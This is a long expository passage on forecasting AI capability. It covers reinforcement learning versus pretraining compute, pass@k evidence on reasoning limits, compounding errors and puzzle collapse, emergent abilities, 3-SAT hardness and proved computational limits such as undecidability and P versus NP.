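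A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In one small chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Pretraining was the better use of compute when it was limited, because reinforcement learning had too little to build on. If performance stops improving during reinforcement learning, the next improvement may therefore have to come from pretraining.

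### Training compute against thinking time

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more thinking. Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, ten times the training improves performance only about as much as three times the thinking, whereas in Jones's Hex experiments it improved performance about as much as fifteen times the search.

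Developers could at first make large increases in the compute used for reinforcement learning because they started from very little. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A 27-fold increase would make the two about equal, and a 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times the pretraining compute. Ord concludes that large increases will soon be impractical and that most further gains from reinforcement learning will require longer, costlier reasoning.

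Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Ord's ratio describes particular models, and Khatri and colleagues showed how much more a better training recipe can achieve with the same compute. The estimate therefore supports the claim that simply extending an existing recipe gets expensive more strongly than the claim that future training will have the same returns.

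### The dispute over base-model limits

A more basic question is whether this training teaches models to solve new kinds of problems or only makes them more likely to find solutions they could already reach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

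Training can raise a model's average success per attempt and still reduce the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average success per attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts falls from 96% to 51%.

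Yue and colleagues saw this pattern during training. Success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They read the base model's answers to 25 hard school mathematics problems that it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses were not the main explanation for its success. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses mainly to problems that the base model solves too rarely for correct answers to appear reliably in training groups.

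For *MATH-BEYOND*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) collected 181 high-school competition problems, each of which at least one of several small open models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They then gave the trained version of each base model 1,024 attempts at the problems that base model had failed. The distilled models in the table learned from a stronger model's written reasoning.

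| Trained model | Method | Base model's failures | Share then solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5% |
| ProRL 1.5B, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66% |

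Small models could evidently learn to solve many of these problems, but they seldom did so through reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose because the distilled models had different base models and training. Some of the small gains may also be due to luck. A base model with a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would usually fail all 1,024 attempts, but it would have about a one in five chance of solving it at least once in another 1,024. Running the base models again would show how much of the gain came from training.

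*OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) reports a similar limit in problems built from templates with adjustable difficulty. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems raised the success rate of 7-billion-parameter models by 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 points on somewhat harder ones. But training on difficulty levels 1 to 4 barely improved performance on level 5. This is good evidence that success on easier problems does not always carry over to harder ones, although 1,000 problems is a small training set.

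### Problems solved only after training

ProRL (2025) is the best-known evidence on the other side. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on varied reasoning tasks for 16,000 processor-hours and found solution strategies the base model did not have. Its models' results on MATH-Beyond suggest that the gains did not extend to most of the competition problems the base model could not solve.

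A clearer case is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed only one that the starting model solved. The trained model also solved more problems in eight attempts than the starting model did in 256. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

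Cheng and colleagues found that whether training raises or lowers success over many attempts depends on the task and the training data. In most comparisons, especially in mathematics, the trained model did worse than the base model at 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, adding code to the training data reversed the effect of training on success over many attempts.

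They also found that the trained model used fewer solution strategies per question than the base model, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because one that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

When a trained model solves a problem that the base model never solved, training may only have made a rare solution more likely. If training raises the chance of success on each attempt from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from about 1% to almost 100%. Cheng and colleagues proved that changing how often a model uses each of its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a given number of attempts. Shen and colleagues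 saw both effects in chess. On hard puzzles, training made correct moves that had been nearly absent more likely, but it also made wrong moves more likely, and the larger models' success rate within 16 attempts stayed almost flat.

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a solution costs a thousandth as much, whether or not the strategy is new. Whether it is new matters more for forecasting. If training can only strengthen solutions that the starting model sometimes finds, harder problems will eventually require a better starting model, outside help or easier steps along the way. The evidence supports this as a common limit of ordinary training on small open models, but not as a universal rule that the starting model limits what training can achieve.

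### Supplying the missing signal

A graded curriculum is meant to keep problems at the edge of the model's ability. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at one level and 1% at the next. If training on the easier level raises success on the harder one to 10%, the share of useful groups there rises from 15% to 81%, and training can continue. The cost per level stays roughly constant if each level prepares the model equally well for the next, but if the benefit weakens, as it did between levels 4 and 5 in OMEGA, the cost rises or progress stops.

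Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the effect of a curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem from each model to find the edge of its ability. Each model then studied a stronger model's solutions to ten problems it could barely solve and ten just out of its reach, before practising on a suitable range of problems with reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times.

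Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered success within 256 attempts by half a point on average, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. The base models failed test problems in 538 cases, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The curriculum-trained models also failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded, leaving 350 failures in total.

The stronger model's solutions contributed an unknown part of the gain, so this is not evidence for reinforcement learning alone. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low. A DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason solved only 15% of a standard mathematics test at the first attempt, so part of the improvement may have come from better formatting or from finishing within the length limit. For one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, ordinary training did better than the curriculum on two of the three tests.

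Checking partial progress reduces the compute needed for search and also provides a training signal. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas and the model proves each in 1 of 30 attempts. With 16 attempts per group, fewer than 2% of groups contain a complete proof, but 42% of groups working on a single lemma contain a success.

Learning the parts of a problem does not guarantee that a model can combine them. Models that Dziri trained separately on finding greatest common divisors and solving polynomial equations did well on each, but their performance dropped sharply on problems that required both. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found the same obstacle in synthetic tasks with three small models. Models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough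 to make reinforcement learning effective. Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach combination by itself. Qu cites an experiment in which models that knew two functions learned through it to apply one after the other.

A model can also write its own practice problems, for example by weakening a theorem or adding an assumption. Lean can check any proof the model finds, so nobody has to supply an answer key. The developer can keep the problems that the model solves some of the time and discard those it always or never solves. This is the nearest equivalent in mathematics to a game program that plays itself, but a Lean check doesn't show whether a practice problem is worth solving. A model could keep producing easy variations without learning the idea needed to prove the original theorem.

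### Telling an exhausted recipe from a real limit

When a training run appears to level off, a developer should check the grader first. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found seven ways in which automatic graders misjudged mathematical answers, such as mistaking an intermediate result for the final one. The developer can then test whether the run has really levelled off by fitting a straight line and a sigmoid to the first half and using each to predict the second. If both predict it equally well, the developer can continue the run.

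If the plateau is real, the unsolved problems help show its cause. Qu proposes measuring how often the starting model produces a complete solution and whether it can perform each step when given the earlier ones. The table combines these measurements with the causes described above.

| Finding | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves nearly all the training problems | The problem set is used up | Harder problems |
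| Many answers hit the length limit | Too few tokens per answer | A longer limit |
| The starting model solves the remaining problems occasionally | Successes are too rare in training | More attempts at these problems, or a curriculum |
| It never solves them but can do every step | It cannot combine the steps | Worked combinations, or rewards for partial solutions |
| It fails at some of the steps | It lacks a skill | More pretraining, or a stronger model's examples |

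Suppose a model still fails 400 of 1,000 held-out problems after training. The developer samples 1,000 answers to each of the 400 from the starting model, which solves 150 of them at least once. Of the other 250 problems, it can do every step individually in 180 and fails at some steps in 70. More training of the same kind might help with the 150, but the 180 probably need practice in combining steps, and the 70 need something the model has not learned.

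The developer then trains on worked combinations from separate problems of the same kind and gives the new model 1,000 attempts at each of the 180 problems. To allow for luck, the starting model also gets another 1,000 attempts at each. If the new model solves 90 and the starting model solves 10, the old recipe caused much of the plateau. If they solve 12 and 10, this remedy has failed, and the developer should try a longer limit, a curriculum and a larger model before blaming the approach. A plateau that persists through all these changes, on several sets of problems, is much stronger evidence of a limit than the asymptote of any single run.

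## Finding out whether success fails suddenly

The level at which training plateaus shows how far one recipe can take a model. A forecaster also needs to know whether success fades gradually or drops to almost nothing on problems just beyond the model's reach. An abrupt drop would matter for training too, because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

A sudden drop in one model's success rate as problems get harder is easy to confuse with sudden jumps, from one model to the next, in the frontier, meaning the hardest problems that any model can solve. Every model can have a sudden drop even while the frontier advances steadily, because each new model's drop can come at a slightly higher difficulty.

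### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability s, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is sⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693.

Researchers often study this with the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. The table gives the chance of a flawless solution.

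| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 86% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 14 | 16,383 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 19% |

A model with 99.9% accuracy per move is fairly reliable at 8 disks but almost always fails at 12. Cutting the error rate to a tenth moves this decline about 3.3 disks higher. If error rates fell by the same percentage every year, the number of disks models could handle would rise by the same amount every year, but each model would still go from usually succeeding to usually failing within a few disks.

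Whether this drop looks sudden depends on whether difficulty is measured by solution length or by number of disks. With independent errors, the length at which success falls to 10% is always about 22 times the length at which it is 90%, but adding only four or five disks increases the length by that much.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress on long ones. If a model's accuracy per step is s, the longest task it completes with probability q has ln q / ln s steps. For a model that starts at 50% per step, the length it completes half the time keeps doubling if accuracy per step rises to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. A test of single steps would show shrinking gains while the length of task the model could complete grew exponentially.

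### Constant failure rates and the evidence against them

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's tasks. Ord assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. The chance of success then halves with each fixed increase in task length, and the AI's half-life is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The model has one parameter for each AI, yet Ord judged that it fitted the data about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. It predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

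Later data fit a constant failure rate less well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as its 50% horizons, rather than the third that a constant rate predicts. People also did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours (eight half-lives), but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length.

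Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), to METR's data. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, success falls gradually, dropping from 90% to 10% only when a task becomes about 170 times longer.

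However, a curve for a whole set of tasks cannot show what happens within each task. For example, every task could have a constant failure rate, with a half-life of 15 minutes for half the tasks and four hours for the other half.

| Task length | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Average | Average if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
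| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 0.002% | 50% | 25% | 0.6% |

At longer lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks, so the average success rate falls slowly and the failure rate seems to decline. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no Weibull or METR-style curve, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

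Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate within every task is constant, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 36% of the time, the same rate as one run of a two-hour task. If the two runs both succeed more often than the single longer run, the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

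METR's data somewhat favor a rising rate. For the typical leading model on the newer set of tasks, two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as one run of a task 1.4 times as long. On the older set, the result was statistically clear for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. But on the newer set, it was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The pattern would also appear if human time were a loose measure of how hard each task is for AI.

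METR's gentle curves may therefore be averages of much steeper ones. If Zhao's figure of 1.4 is accurate, success on a single kind of task drops from 90% to 10% when the task becomes about five times longer. Testing this properly requires measuring success on the same task at several lengths.

Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needed no planning, and most models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

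To find out why, Sinha and colleagues set the share of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes on the 100th turn when the record contained more errors, even though the scoring did not penalise them for starting from a wrong total. Larger models handled long records better, but not records full of errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

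In a separate test, the models had to add up as many words as they could in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, these results would mean one error in about 10,000, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. At those rates, all three would score almost perfectly on a test of single additions.

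### The dispute over collapsing puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported what looked like truly sudden failure. They tested reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on four puzzles, making each puzzle larger one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, and another, Blocks World, involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In Checker Jumping, two groups of checkers swap places along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

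On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. As their accuracy neared zero, reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

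*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the findings as a serious blow to hopes for general AI but conceded that many people also fail at eight disks. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objected that the Apple team had overlooked mundane explanations.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, proposed several explanations for the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. One was that models cut their answers short because they reach the output limit or predict they will. At ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine, as Lawsen acknowledged. Shojaee and colleagues added in a revised version of their paper that on eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in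 *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks. Output limits therefore explain little of the collapse on this puzzle.

Lawsen's second objection was correct. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so models had lost marks in the original test for failing impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

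Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. Both tests are reasonable, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI can solve a problem should count solutions that use a program.

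### Why the collapse is so steep

Independent errors at a constant rate do not fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results. If half of all attempts have gone wrong by move 40, a constant rate implies that only about 1% will complete the 255 moves for eight disks, which fits the collapse. But it also implies that only 58% will complete the 31 moves for five disks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect.

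Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a curve that starts flatter and then falls faster. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that small errors in attention build up over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In the version of their formula with two independent directions of error, the chance of success on a task of length c is

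1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where r measures the noise. The next table compares this curve with independent errors when both give a 50% chance at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

With accumulating errors, success falls from 90% to 10% while the task becomes 4.7 times longer, which is little more than two disks.

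To test the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked three reasoning models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula described the decline well. It also worked for most of their other seven tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

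A good fit does not prove that attention errors cause the collapse, and a version with a different assumption about how noise grows fitted about as well. Still, these models failed when they only had to follow a rule, so the collapse is poor evidence that they could not work out a solution. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that supplying the method did not help, but they counted following steps reliably as part of reasoning. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call this weakness a failure of reasoning.

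If the weakness lies in carrying out steps, repeating each step should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system called a language model many times and chose each move by voting.

Suppose each call gets a move wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. With one call per move, the chance of completing a million-move puzzle is practically zero. A majority vote among seven calls is wrong about once in three million moves, which raises the chance to 70%, and nine calls raise it to 99%. The number of calls per move has to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks need not take much more compute per move.

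Voting works only if the task divides into small steps and the model calls do not share the same mistake. Reliable checks along the way can control errors instead. Majumdar proves that errors can build up only so far if a perfect checker corrects the output at intervals.

Collapse is still reported in newer models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, three of them from the Apple study. They report that accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain difficulty. They expected a model that truly follows an algorithm to decline gradually, and read an abrupt decline as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But they also give the formula for compounding errors, under which a model that follows the right algorithm with occasional errors would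 fail abruptly on the Tower of Hanoi. They define the collapse point as the difficulty at which accuracy falls fastest, but this doesn't show whether a decline is abrupt, because even a gradual decline has a steepest point.

### Problems that are hardest in the middle

Some sudden drops in success come from the problems themselves. The best-known example is 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that can each be true or false. Each clause sets a condition on three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true," and the solver has to satisfy every clause. To create a random problem, a program picks three variables at random for each clause and flips a coin for each one to decide whether the clause says it is true or false.

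A clause rules out one of the eight possible settings of its three variables, so a random guess satisfies it with probability 7/8. With n variables and m clauses, the expected number of solutions is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. The table uses this formula with n = 100.

| Clauses per variable | Expected number of solutions | Share of problems with a solution | Typical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 10¹² | nearly all | easy |
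| 4.27 | 2 × 10⁵ | about half | hardest |
| 6 | 0.00002 | almost none | easier again |

The average of 200,000 solutions in the middle row is misleading because about half the problems have none and a few have an enormous number. As the number of variables grows, the change from almost always solvable to almost never solvable becomes sharper and settles near 4.27 clauses per variable.

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque showed in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992) that finding an answer takes longest near this boundary. A search program soon finds one of the many solutions when there are fewer clauses, and soon runs into contradictions and can stop when there are more. Near the boundary, it often has to follow a promising line for a long time before reaching a contradiction.

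The position of the boundary depends only on how the problems are made. Search programs that work in very different ways also slow down near it. A faster program can solve larger problems, but the ones near 4.27 still take it the longest. This doesn't prove that every method must be slow there. If each clause instead requires an odd number of its three conditions to hold, the problems have a similar boundary, but a computer can solve them quickly with the elimination method that schools teach for linear equations.

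Adding clauses to a small 3-SAT problem first makes it harder, then easier. A forecaster who saw only the initial fall in success might expect total failure with still more clauses. River Crossing has a similar pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, the largest solvable puzzle with a boat that size.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues tested language models on random 3-SAT problems on both sides of the boundary (*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, 2025). Accuracy dropped on the hard problems near the boundary, though less for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for the others. They concluded that most of the models relied on statistical shortcuts.

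The scoring method alone can produce such a dip. If a model only has to say whether a solution exists, it can count the clauses and answer yes when there are fewer than 4.27 per variable and no when there are more. This shortcut is almost always right far from that boundary but right only half the time close to it. Asking for the solution itself gives stronger evidence, because a program can quickly check it.

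### Jumps from one model to the next

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the clearest claim that the frontier moves in jumps. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero in arithmetic over a wide range of training compute, and then scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

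Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates many of these jumps. For example, a test might count a ten-token answer as correct only if every token is right.

| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress on individual tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by a breakthrough when only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice. Larger sets of questions also helped reveal gradual improvement, because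 a small set can't distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from zero.

This reply does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. Users also often need the whole answer to be right. One false step invalidates a proof, so a jump in how often models produce correct proofs matters even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. Partial scores can give a forecaster advance warning of such a jump.

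A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Compounding errors could explain part of this rise. If the score were a simple success rate and each success needed a long chain of correct choices, going from 1% to 70.3% would require cutting the error rate per choice by a factor of 13, however long the chain. Doing that in eight months means halving the error rate about every two months. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, halving it doubles the time horizon, and METR's time horizons have recently doubled every three to four months. So even if errors compound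 this way, progress on ARC-AGI-3 was unusually fast.

Two scores eight months apart cannot show whether the rise came in one jump or several smaller steps. Results from models released in between would help, especially if they included partial progress in each environment. The 30-point gap between the two setups also shows that a low score can reflect how a model is connected to a test as well as its ability.

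### Checking an apparent cliff

Suppose a model solves 24 of 25 puzzles at one size and none of 25 at the next. Chance could exaggerate the drop, since the true success rates could plausibly be as close as 80% and 14%. But if the larger puzzle takes twice as many steps, independent errors at each step would reduce 80% only to 64%, which leaves most of the drop unexplained. Five checks help find the cause.

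1. Score partial progress. Record how far each attempt gets before its first mistake. If attempts typically last about 40 steps at every size, small errors are adding up. If they all fail at the same step, that step may need a skill the model lacks.

2. Use smaller steps in difficulty. An extra disk doubles the length of the Tower of Hanoi, so a decline that is gradual in moves can look like a cliff in disks. Asking for the first 50, 100 or 150 moves, as Raju and Netrapalli did, shows the shape in between. More attempts at each size also reduce the role of chance.

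3. Raise the budget. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, designed search tasks that give no clue to where the targets are. A model that can inspect T of N items finds all k targets with a probability of about (T/N)ᵏ. With four targets, doubling the budget can raise success from 5% to 80%. If success rises like this, the model was short of budget. If it hardly changes, the cause lies elsewhere.

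4. Allow tools. A model that fails to write out a thousand moves may write a correct program in a few lines. If it does, the cliff applies to working without tools, and the forecaster should not extend it to systems that can run code.

5. Retest with the next model. If its success falls off in the same way but at a greater difficulty, the cliff is moving, and several models in a row will show how fast. If every model fails at exactly the same size, the forecaster should examine the problems. They may have no solution, like River Crossing with six pairs and a boat for three, or they may lie at a hardness peak like the one in 3-SAT.

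## Limits set by computation and proof

When every model fails at the same problem size, the cause may be the problem itself. Mathematicians have proved that no computer can do certain tasks, and they suspect the same of many others. A forecaster told that a task is intractable should check whether the limit has been proved or only assumed, and whether it matters at the problem sizes people care about.

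### Limits that mathematicians have proved

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. The best-known example, which Alan Turing gave in 1936, is the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program H could always decide this, a programmer could write a second program that runs H on its own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to every nontrivial question about what programs compute.

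These theorems rule out a single method for all programs, but they don't make any particular program impossible to analyse. A program that searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis stops only if it finds one, and the proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 shows that it will never stop. Programmers can also write code that is easy to analyse. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, points out that people knew how most well-designed programs worked, though neural networks are different.

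As far as anyone knows, people face the same limit. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no fixed program can prove. The usual reply is that people would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and they don't know this.

Other problems have a method that always works but becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, any algorithm that works out who wins from a given position needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Because the theorem is about growth, it sets no limit on the ordinary 8×8 board. It also concerns perfect play, which an engine does not need to beat its opponents.

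Difficulty grows even more steeply for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. A program can determine whether any such statement is true. However, Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that for large enough n, any program takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of n symbols, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, the bound would be about 4 billion steps at 50 symbols and 10³⁰⁸ at 100. The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs, so some fairly short true statements have no proof short enough to write down or check.

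Proof length can also depend on the axioms. Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 shows that, for any computable factor, a stronger system of axioms shortens some proofs by at least that factor. Consider the sentence "this sentence has no proof in ordinary arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true, because a proof that short would also refute it. One can prove it in arithmetic by checking every shorter string of symbols, but the proof has at least a googolplex symbols. With the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent, the proof takes a few pages.

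Gödel's theorem therefore implies that a solver confined to the weaker system cannot write out certain proofs, however intelligent it is. A solver can adopt stronger axioms, as human mathematicians do, but the new axioms might be wrong. Stronger axioms also do not remove the problem entirely, because Fischer and Rabin's bound holds for every fixed set of sound axioms that a program can recognise.

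### P versus NP

Most hard problems of practical interest have no proved limit of this kind. They belong to NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, so NP is the formal counterpart of verifiable tasks. P is the class of problems that a program can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

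In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta who wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups. Computer scientists call this problem NP-complete, along with tens of thousands of others, including 3-SAT. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all, and such a method exists if P equals NP.

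Small changes in the rules can make a problem even harder. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Computational Complexity, 2026) mentions that deciding whether a player of *Super Mario Brothers* can reach a given level is NP-complete, and that other versions of the question are undecidable.

Finding a formal proof of limited length is also a problem in NP. If P equalled NP, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). If P does not equal NP, no program can do this for every theorem, but one might still do it for nearly all the theorems that mathematicians want to prove, because P versus NP concerns the worst cases. As with random 3-SAT, the hard cases may lie in a narrow region. Either answer could matter little in practice. A proof that P equals NP might come with an algorithm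 too slow to use, and a proof that P does not equal NP would not stop existing programs from solving the cases that people actually have.

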